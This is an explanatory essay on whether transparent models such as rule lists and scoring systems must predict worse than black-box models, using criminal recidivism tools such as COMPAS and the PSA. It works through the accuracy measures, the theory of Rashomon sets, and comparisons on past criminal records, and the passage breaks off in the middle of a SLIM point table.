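# Are transparent models necessarily weaker than black-box models? Criminal recidivism prediction as a test case

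## The question, the two kinds of model, and how a risk score is judged

A predictive model takes facts about a case and forecasts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a defendant will commit another crime. Some models are small enough that a person can work out the forecast with pencil and paper. Others pass the same facts through thousands or even billions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they reach the forecast. Many people who build or buy these systems assume that the small models must predict worse. Predicting criminal recidivism, or reoffending, has become the best-known test of that assumption, partly because US courts already use risk scores and partly because journalists and researchers have obtained records to check them against.

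In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions to users. In its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It wrote that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. A day later the programme's manager showed applicants a chart of this idea. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) put prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal, and placed more than a dozen methods so that accuracy fell as explainability rose.

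Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds transparent models, criticized the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She pointed out that nobody had generated it from data and that neither axis has units. It is also unclear which methods a fair version would compare, since comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would measure three decades of progress along with any accuracy lost to simplicity. She also objected to comparing models on one fixed dataset. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on such a dataset, while larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. She concluded that it is a myth that accuracy must necessarily be traded for transparency.

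DARPA's staff presented the chart as an illustration, not a measurement. Gunning's slide has the word "notional" beside the explainability label. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha called the chart a "notional graph" and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. Turek printed "notional" under the chart's title in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation. So Rudin is right that the chart is not evidence, though the claim she attacks is stronger than most of what DARPA wrote. The real disagreement is over the word "inherent", because an inherent tension would appear on every task, while one that occurs "often" allows exceptions.

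### Always, usually, or on this task

People who call transparent models weaker can mean different things. Some may mean that a transparent model always predicts worse than the best black box. One task on which a transparent model predicts just as well is enough to refute this, which is why a well-studied case such as recidivism matters so much.

People who call transparent models weaker may mean only that they usually predict worse. The statistician Leo Breiman took this view in 2001, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). One counterexample can't refute a claim about what usually happens. Testing it requires comparing models across many tasks, and the result depends on which tasks are included. Rudin holds that very small models do about as well as complicated ones on most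 tabular data (rows and columns in which each column already has a meaning, such as age) when chance plays a large part in the outcome. She accepts that neural networks dominate image analysis and language. Someone who tests models mostly on court and hospital records will therefore reach a different conclusion from someone who tests them mostly on photographs.

Or they may mean that a transparent model predicts worse on the task at hand, which can only be settled by measuring both models on that task. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for example, the black box ranked about 917 of every 1,000 pairs of cases correctly, and a transparent model fitted to the same outcomes ranked 900 correctly. That is a small but real loss in accuracy, but a court can't infer from it how the two kinds of model would compare on its own data.

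Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these claims with one another. *Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that whether the trade-off exists is still contentious. According to the paper, sceptics accept the trade-off in theory but think it is rare in practice, and they attribute part of the confusion to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability. The size of the performance gap also matters for trust. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a stronger black box.

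### Transparent models, black boxes and explanations

A transparent model, which many researchers call "interpretable", is one whose whole computation a person can follow. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a reader can see how all the inputs act together to models that only satisfy some sensible constraint, such as a risk that never falls as the number of past arrests grows. For tabular data, a useful rule of thumb is that a model should have few terms (be "sparse"), because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

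A model can be called a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep neural networks are, or because its owner keeps it secret. The two often occur together, but not always. COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants and prisoners, is secret, but Rudin judges from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

If a secret formula is itself simple, then a short list of rules that predicts equally well doesn't show whether complexity improves accuracy. To find out, researchers have to use the same data to compare the short list with a model known to be complex. A company could publish its secret formula without making the predictions any less accurate.

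People can explain either kind of black box after training by producing a second, simpler account of its output, called a post-hoc explanation. This explanation may not match what the model computes. Rudin argues that if it matched everywhere, the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's output can give the wrong reasons for it. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in US data, an explanation could reproduce most of the model's output with a rule about race, giving a defendant a false idea of why the score was high.

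Rudin's argument shows that explanations can be unfaithful, but not how much they lose in practice. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found that a black box with explanations kept its accuracy and lost little of what the transparent model would have shown. In the same work, however, the natural way to read the output of LIME, a popular explanation tool, reversed the direction of every explanation, and the researchers caught the error only during development.

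### What the models look like

A **rule list** is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
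- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by minimising a precise quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are enormously many possible lists, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one. On the Broward data, it found the best list in under a minute.

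A **scoring system** adds small whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. In Rudin's example, produced by the RiskSLIM algorithm, a person gets one point for each of four facts that applies, including having two or more prior arrests and being 18 to 24 at release. A person aged 40 or over loses a point. Totals run from −1 to 4, and the corresponding risks of arrest within three years are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. These percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, a risk of 11.9%, and a 20-year-old with none scores 1, a risk of 50%.

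A **shallow decision tree** is a short series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. In an invented example, the first question is whether the person has more than two prior arrests. If so, the next question is whether the person is under 30, and the predicted risk is 60% for yes and 40% for no. If not, the next question is whether the person is under 25, and the predicted risk is 35% for yes and 15% for no. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which one of the two answers to each question always ends the questioning.

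An **additive model**, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, draws one curve per input and adds up their heights, sometimes with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. In an invented example, everyone starts at −1. The age curve adds 0.9 at age 20, falls through the twenties and thirties, and levels off at −0.5 from age 45. The prior-arrests curve adds 0 for no arrests and 0.6 for two. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests totals 0.5, which the same S-shaped conversion, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), turns into a risk of 62%. A 50-year-old with no prior arrests totals −1.5, or 18%. The curves allow the effect of an extra year to vary with age. In a plain linear model each extra year must change the score by the same amount, and Rudin knows of no criminal justice model for which that is appropriate, since risk falls with age and then flattens out.

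Boosted trees instead add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so examining any single tree doesn't explain much about the total. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. It can have billions of weights, and a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

### What a recidivism tool predicts

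Recidivism tools predict whether an officially recorded event will occur within a set period. Nearly all of them use age and criminal history, and some also use answers from a questionnaire.

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, makes COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han et al., 2020) lists jurisdictions that use it in states including Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico. Each pretrial defendant receives scores from 1 to 10 for general recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The formula is a trade secret. Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, argued that relying on COMPAS violated his right to due process, but in 2016 the state's supreme court let judges consider the scores as long as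 written warnings accompany them.

Outsiders disagree about how many facts go into the COMPAS risk score, which a published formula would settle. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe declined to share its calculations but said the basics of its formula included education and employment. These are among the 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from records. Rudin assumes that all 137 answers affect the score, and objects that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. The company, now equivant, disputes this assumption in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which says that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. If only ten answers counted, the same rate of mistyping would affect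 about one score in ten.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is open in this way. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it to help judges decide whether to release people awaiting trial, though the judge still makes the final decision. APPR, the organisation that supports the tool's users, explains in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that the tool is free, that its factors and method of calculation are public, and that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide.

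The PSA is a scoring system. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, its developers began with about 1.5 million cases and narrowed them to the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. They kept nine of 960 candidate risk factors. Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography. APPR's *How the PSA Works* shows that different subsets of the nine factors produce three forecasts. Seven factors, including age, a pending charge and prior convictions, produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest. Four produce a similar score for the risk of missing a court date, and five determine whether the report carries a warning flag for violence.

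These tools predict what police and courts record, because nobody has a full record of crime itself, and their definitions vary. The PSA counts any arrest during pretrial release, including one by summons, while Wang and colleagues count a new charge only if it ends in conviction, within six months or two years. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and some people whom the police arrest are innocent. Requiring a conviction excludes some of those innocent people but misses more offences, since a prosecutor may drop a case against a guilty person. Two people who behave identically will also have different records if police patrol one's neighbourhood more heavily, and critics whom Wang and colleagues cite want to abolish risk assessment because they believe arrest records carry racial bias. A model can therefore predict arrests well and crime less well, and testing it against arrest records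 will not show the difference.

These worries became a public dispute in 2016. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica compared Broward County defendants' COMPAS scores with their records over the next two years. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the report relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS itself.

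Defenders of the score could point to another comparison in ProPublica's tables. Of the people whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The two findings are compatible because the overall rates in those tables differed, with 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants having a new arrest. When recorded rates differ that much, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups will generally rate a larger share of the higher-rate group's non-reoffenders as medium or high risk. Transparency would have let both sides see what went into the score, but it would not have removed this pattern, since follow-up research that Wang and colleagues describe found a similar disparity in a model that used only age.

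### Judging a score: AUC, Brier score and calibration

Most comparisons of recidivism models rely on a few measures. The example below illustrates them with five invented defendants, showing one model's forecasts next to a second set that halves each of them. The squared gap is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not.

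| Defendant | Reoffended? | Forecast | Squared gap | Halved forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.35 | 0.423 |
| B | no | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.20 | 0.640 |
| D | no | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| E | no | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.172 | 0.20 | 0.233 |

The share of correct predictions is an obvious but poor measure of a risk score. If a court treats any forecast above 0.5 as a prediction of reoffending, the original model is right about A, D and E and wrong about B and C, so it is 60% accurate. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would also be 60% accurate.

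The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The two reoffenders (A and C) and three non-reoffenders (B, D and E) form six pairs. A outranks B, D and E, and C outranks D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ties count as half, which puts a yes-or-no rule list at a disadvantage because it gives both people in most pairs the same score.

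Halving every forecast does not change the order of the defendants, so the AUC stays at 0.83. But the halved forecasts are worse, because they imply that one defendant in five will reoffend when two in five did. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, rises from 0.172 to 0.233, and a lower score is better. The halved forecasts therefore score only slightly better than giving all five defendants the same forecast of 0.4, which scores 0.24.

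The halved model's fault is poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a risk of 30%, about 30% go on to reoffend. Five people are far too few to check this properly, so researchers sort hundreds or thousands into bands of similar risk and compare each band's average forecast with the share who reoffended. With only five, we can just compare overall averages. The original model's average forecast is 0.40, which matches the actual rate, while the halved model's is 0.20. Good calibration is not enough on its own either. The uniform forecast of 0.4 matches the overall rate perfectly but has an AUC of 0.5, because it gives every defendant the same risk.

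Which measure matters depends on how the score is used. An agency with room for 100 people on a supervision programme needs people ranked correctly by risk. If a judge reads "50%" on a form, that probability has to be accurate. COMPAS reports a score from 1 to 10, so a researcher can compute its AUC directly but has to convert each score into a probability before computing a Brier score.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's Broward County file left out non-reoffenders who could not be followed for a full two years but kept reoffenders from the same period. This mistake raised the two-year recidivism rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, on which the AUC depends. A model fitted to the uncorrected file can therefore rank defendants about as well as it should and still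 overstate their risk by roughly a quarter.

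## What theory says about when a simple model can match a complex one

Mathematics can settle part of the question before anyone compares scores on real records. The usual reason for expecting a transparent model to do worse is an argument from inclusion. Suppose an analyst can choose from a large class of models, only some of which are simple enough to follow. Every transparent model then belongs to the large class as well, so the best model in the large class must be at least as good as the best transparent one:

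lowest error in the large class ≤ lowest error among its transparent models

The argument is sound, and it applies to many of the models that people compare in practice. A boosted model can reproduce a shallow tree by stopping after one tree, and a neural network without its middle layers is a linear model. But the argument shows only that the best model in the larger class is at least as accurate as the best transparent one. If one of the best models in the larger class happens to be transparent, choosing it loses no accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise describes the trade-off as arising when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

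### Why the smaller class sometimes wins

The inequality compares the best model in each class, but identifying those models would require knowing how every future case will turn out. Analysts instead pick the model that best fits a limited set of records. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) use this fact to analyze how requiring interpretability affects accuracy. They split a model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error, which is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data.

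Restricting the choice to transparent models can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. In the invented example below, the transparent class has a lower total error than the larger class when there are 500 records, but a higher one when there are 500,000.

| Class | Approximation error | Estimation error, 500 records | Total | Estimation error, 500,000 records | Total |
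|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30% | 5% | 35% | 0.2% | 30.2% |
| Transparent | 31% | 1% | 32% | 0.0% | 31.0% |

The estimation errors in the table shrink at the rate that standard learning theory gives as an upper limit, which is proportional to

√(capacity of the class / number of records)

One measure of a model class's capacity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For a given VC dimension, the upper limit on estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so a thousand times as many records cuts the limit by a factor of about 32. The actual estimation error can be much smaller than the limit, even for a large class.

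The square root also applies only when the best model still makes a fair number of mistakes. When some model in the large class makes almost none, the limit can fall to capacity divided by records. For example, with 10,000 records and ignoring constants, a large class with a capacity of 100 that contains a nearly perfect model has a limit of 100/10,000, or 1%. A transparent class with a capacity of 10 and no such model has a limit of √(10/10,000), or about 3%. When near-perfect prediction is possible, the large class may therefore have less of both kinds of error.

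Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. They don't define interpretability, and assume only that someone can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training records. Their analysis therefore applies to both rule lists and point tables, but a court can't use it to determine which relationship to expect. That depends on the data, particularly on how well the outcome can be predicted at all.

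### The errors that no model can remove

Suppose a court knows only whether each defendant is under 25 and whether they have two or more prior arrests. The table shows 1,000 invented defendants and the true reoffending rate in each of the four groups.

| Group | People | Reoffend | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, two or more arrests | 200 | 70% | yes | 140 |
| Under 25, fewer than two | 200 | 40% | no | 120 |
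| 25 or over, two or more arrests | 300 | 55% | yes | 165 |
| 25 or over, fewer than two | 300 | 20% | no | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 44.5% | | 665 |

The best achievable accuracy is 66.5%. A model that uses only these facts must make the same prediction for everyone in a group, and it is most accurate when it predicts the group's majority outcome. The same limit applies to a neural network with a billion weights. It could memorise which of 1,000 past defendants reoffended, but that would not help it predict the next 1,000. Statisticians call the remaining 33.5% the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any model can achieve using these facts.

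A very simple model reaches this floor. The rule "predict reoffending if the person has two or more prior arrests" gives the best prediction in all four groups without using age. But models that tie in accuracy can still differ on other measures, and this rule does slightly worse than a four-row table of the true rates when the court wants probabilities. With forecasts of 61% for people with two or more prior arrests and 28% for everyone else, the rule's Brier score is 0.220, compared with 0.212 for the table.

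Only new information can reduce the lowest achievable error rate. Suppose the court also learns who has a job, and that half of the 300 older defendants with two or more arrests have one. Suppose 30% of those with a job reoffend, compared with 80% of those without. The best predictions for this group are now correct for 225 people instead of 165, which raises overall accuracy to 72.5%. The model needs one more question to use this information, but it's still easy to follow.

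Real files hold many more facts, which could give a complex model an advantage. If all 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire were yes-or-no questions, they would divide people into about 10^41 groups, nearly all of them empty. No one could list the rate for each group, so every model has to assume something about how the facts combine. The noise floor limits how accurate any model can be, but a short list of rules may not reach that limit.

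The floor also varies widely between tasks. Rudin uses this to explain why neural networks dominate image analysis but not noisy problems, where the same facts can lead to different outcomes. Whether a given picture contains a chair never changes, so the floor in image analysis is close to zero, and a model that combines thousands of individually meaningless pixels has a lot of room to improve.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one among them

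The noise floor explains why complex models can stop improving, but not why simple ones should catch up. Rudin's answer starts from what Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman used this to criticize statisticians who fitted one model and drew conclusions about nature from it, since a colleague could fit another model just as well and conclude something else. Rudin argues that the effect undercuts the "conflict between simplicity and accuracy" that Breiman described in the same paper, because when many different models are good, some are likely to be simple.

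Researchers make this precise with the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error is close to the lowest:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

The analyst chooses the margin θ. The four groups above allow only 16 different yes-or-no models, since each model gives one answer per group. With θ at 5 percentage points, three of them qualify. The best predicts reoffending for anyone with two or more arrests. The second predicts it only for those who are also under 25, and is 3 points worse. The third predicts it for anyone who is under 25 or has two or more arrests, and is 4 points worse. The Rashomon ratio, the share of the class that falls in the set, is 3/16. The choice between nearly tied rules can still matter to defendants, because the first two disagree about 300 of the 1,000 people.

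Semenova, Rudin and Parr turned the intuition into theorems in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), which appeared in 2022 as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They compare a complex class of models with a simple class inside it. Their basic theorem assumes that at least one simple model is in the complex class's Rashomon set, meaning that its error over all future cases is within θ of the lowest that any complex model could achieve. An analyst can then search the simple class alone, and the lowest training error there will probably be close to that lowest future error. With 10,000 records and a million simple models, for example, there is a 95% probability that it will be at most θ plus 1.2 percentage points above that figure and at most 3 points below it.

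The theorem assumes that the good simple model exists. To see when this is likely, Semenova and colleagues first treat the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models.

They call this example artificial, and it is far from what they measured on real datasets. There, even the "large" Rashomon sets made up only about 10^−39 or 10^−40 of the decision trees in the class, so a random sample would need something like 10^39 trees before it was likely to include a good one. If simple models are good, the reason must be how they are spread through the complex class, not that good models are common.

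Their strongest existence theorem therefore assumes two other conditions instead of random sampling. Each good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the measure of error must be smooth, so that similar models have similar errors. The Rashomon set then contains several simple models, and a larger set must contain more of them. Both conditions are plausible for some data. For instance, if risk falls steadily with age from 70% to 10%, a model with ten flat steps can stay within 3 percentage points of the actual risk.

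But the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to the good complex ones, which is harder to satisfy with more inputs. Semenova and colleagues list one approximation result whose error limit falls as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d is the number of inputs. Halving the limit takes twice as many steps with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten. A model with that many steps would be too large for a judge to read, even though it would belong to a class that is "simple" in the mathematical sense.

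Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that analysts cannot check the basic theorem's key assumption, because it concerns future cases, and that most of the other conditions are also hard to verify. Instead, they suggest comparing several very different algorithms. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and a simple model worth searching for. They compared logistic regression, a standard decision-tree algorithm, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public datasets. Where the estimated Rashomon ratio was largest, training accuracy differed by no more than about 5 percentage points between algorithms. This supports the theory only loosely, because a 5-point difference would mean 500 more wrong predictions across 10,000 defendants.

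### How noise makes the set larger

The theorems don't explain why so many datasets about people would have large Rashomon sets in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose that randomness in the outcome is the cause. Part of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose someone flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. A model that used to have error e now has error

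ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

Every model's error moves towards 50%, so the gaps between models are multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If a quarter of the outcomes are flipped, all gaps halve. In the four-group example, the number of models within 5 points of the best rises from three to five. One of the two added models predicts that young people with two or more arrests will not reoffend, although 70% of them do. Its gap to the best model falls from 8 points to 4.

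Noise hides differences between models, so more of them score close to the best. When arrest records are used to predict crime, the implications depend on where the noise comes from. If it comes from chance events in people's lives, such as whether they happen to find work, the models really are about equally good at forecasting. If it comes from the records, two models that predict arrests equally well may differ more in how well they predict crime.

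The 2023 paper also follows a longer route, which runs through the analyst's own choices:

1. Noise makes a model's losses more variable from case to case.
2. With more variable losses, performance on the training records becomes a poorer guide to performance on new ones.
3. The analyst notices this when checking models on held-out records, and switches to a simpler class that does better there.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is close to that class's best model, so an even simpler model may do as well.

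Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises and that their limit on the gap between training and future error rises with it. They also prove, under assumptions about the features and the leaves, that shallower decision trees have larger Rashomon ratios. They rely on experiments for the analyst's choice. As they flipped more outcomes in four real datasets, shallower trees did best on held-out data. When they flipped up to 25% of outcomes in 12 datasets, including the COMPAS records, the number of good trees rose on average.

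The paper concludes that it is a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in fields such as criminal justice. That goes further than its results. The authors say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical limits. A simpler model also isn't necessarily transparent. In another of their experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a boosted model with 100 trees instead of 300 is still a black box. The theory gives analysts of noisy data a good reason to look for a transparent model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

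### Patterns that simple forms cannot express

For some patterns, the usual transparent models fail completely. The standard example is parity, in which there are 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the outcome is positive exactly when an odd number of them are yes. There is no noise, so a perfect model exists.

An additive model can't learn anything here. Knowing one fact leaves the chance of an odd total at 50%, so the best curve for every fact is flat. Knowing any two facts also leaves it at 50%, so adding pairwise terms doesn't help. A model fitted in the usual way to give accurate probabilities forecasts 50% for everyone.

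A decision tree can represent parity, but every path has to check all 20 facts, because the two outcomes remain equally likely until the last fact is checked. The tree therefore needs 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves. A tree with 100 leaves would do better than guessing on fewer than one case in 10,000.

A small neural network with 20 units in its middle layer can compute whether the number of yes facts is odd or even. The first unit switches on if at least one fact is yes, the second if at least two are, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting the units' outputs (+1, −1, +1 and so on) gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. But training a network to find this pattern from examples can be very hard.

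On parity, trees and additive models can lose to a network by the widest possible margin. The loss comes from choosing the wrong kind of simple model rather than from transparency itself, because "count the yeses and see whether the total is odd" is also a model, and it is easy to follow. Parity is an unlikely pattern in criminal records, since it would mean that changing any one answer always reversed whether the person reoffended. Milder versions are possible, where a fact raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others, and an additive model would miss part of those.

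### What averaging over people costs

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) reaches a more general result against simple models. It considers an institution that ranks applicants and accepts the top share. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and has a true value that depends on their features. The paper defines a simple model as one that sorts applicants into cells, as a decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. Each cell is defined by the values of some features and ignores the rest.

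They prove that another rule can always improve on such a model. The better rule accepts applicants with at least as high an average value, and at least as large a share from the disadvantaged group, however many applicants the institution accepts. For some acceptance rates it is strictly better on both counts. The proof needs several conditions:

- Group membership makes no difference to an applicant's true value once all the features are known.
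- The higher the value, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one, relative to lower values.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- At least one cell mixes applicants with different true values.

The paper illustrates the problem with a college that stops reading admissions essays. As an invented example, suppose that each group has 100 applicants, that 60 in the advantaged group and 20 in the disadvantaged group have strong essays, and that only the essay matters. Without it, all 200 applicants look the same, so a college that accepts 20 at random will get about eight strong writers and about ten disadvantaged students. If it instead accepted the 20 disadvantaged students with strong essays, all 20 of its students would be both strong writers and disadvantaged.

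Simplifying also gives the college a reason to discriminate. While it reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it judge quality. Once it stops, knowing the group does help, because 60% of advantaged applicants and 20% of disadvantaged ones write well. A college that cares only about quality would then rank every advantaged applicant above every disadvantaged one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a model ignores group membership and averages over applicants with different values. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks from employers grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

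These results weaken the common assumption that simple models are fairer, but they are less damaging to transparent models than they first appear. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but the gain could be tiny. It also assumes that someone knows every applicant's true value exactly, which removes estimation error, the one source of error that a smaller class of models can reduce. The improved rule may need to treat the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. A more general version of the theorem covers any model that ignores group membership and averages over people who differ, including a black box without access to the essays. A court therefore needs to be careful about which facts it leaves out, whichever kind of model it uses.

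### Existing is not the same as being found

Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be harder than fitting a black box. A computer can improve a neural network's weights in small steps because they can take any value. This doesn't work for the points on a scoring sheet, which must be whole numbers and mostly zero. With 20 candidate facts and points from −10 to 10, there are 21^20 possible sheets, or roughly 3 × 10^26. Finding the best sparse scoring system, rule list or decision tree can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows.

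Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example in which the difficulty comes entirely from requiring the model to take a readable form. The model consists of three short lists of conditions and predicts yes if a person meets every condition on at least one list. Suppose a model of this kind fits the data perfectly. There are few enough such models that a modest number of records would be enough to identify a good one. But no algorithm can reliably find one in a reasonable time unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

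The task becomes easy if the analyst accepts the answer in another form. Any three-list model can be rewritten as a long series of "A or B or C" conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are at most 64,000 such conditions. A computer can start with all of them and remove each one that a known positive case violates. This method needs more records and may produce a model far too long to read, but it is fast. The larger class of models has the advantage here because a computer can search it, even though the best readable model is just as accurate. Reoffending data always contain noise, so the example shows only what can happen.

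The difficulty of the search may also explain part of transparent models' poor reputation. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin replies that he was really grading CART, the algorithm he helped create in 1984. CART chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. According to Rudin, methods like this may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression to whole numbers, a similar shortcut for building scoring systems, also tends to produce inaccurate models.

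Better search has made many of these problems manageable, as the CORELS rule list for Broward County shows. The newest methods look for the whole Rashomon set instead of a single model. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every near-optimal tree of a kind that places the highest-risk cases near the top, so that users reach them after few questions. The algorithm relies on a maximum tree depth, a minimum number of cases per leaf, and features already converted to yes-or-no form. These trees matched or outperformed other interpretable models on many public datasets, which shows progress among transparent models but not whether they match black boxes.

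Exact search also makes failure informative. If CART produces a weak tree, the analyst can't tell whether no good small tree exists or the algorithm failed to find one. An exact method can prove that its tree is the best of its size on the training data. If a black box still predicts much better on new cases, the analyst knows that searching more thoroughly for a tree of that size won't improve the fit, and can try a larger tree, another form of model or better data.

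## Comparisons on past criminal records

Several research groups have compared transparent and black-box models on past criminal records. They take records of people whose later arrests or convictions are known, fit each model to some of the records, and test it on the rest.

In an early dispute, Berk and Bleich (2013) argued that forecasting crime needs modern machine learning because it is substantially more accurate, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden saw no real advantage over logistic regression if the data are prepared properly. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) addressed the question in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* by testing nine methods on six outcomes. Their results depend heavily on which transparent method is considered.

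### Prisoners released in 1994

The records come from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics and cover 33,796 people who left prison in 15 states in 1994. Each record has 48 yes-or-no facts about the person, such as whether they were in a certain age band or had a past arrest for a drug offence. Race is not included. The outcomes are arrests within three years of release.

The new transparent method was SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), which builds scoring systems that give a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability. It looks for the point table that makes the fewest errors while using at most eight facts and whole-number points from −10 to 10. This is one of its tables, which predicts an arrest for any offence if the total is above 1:

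| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 |
| A prior arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

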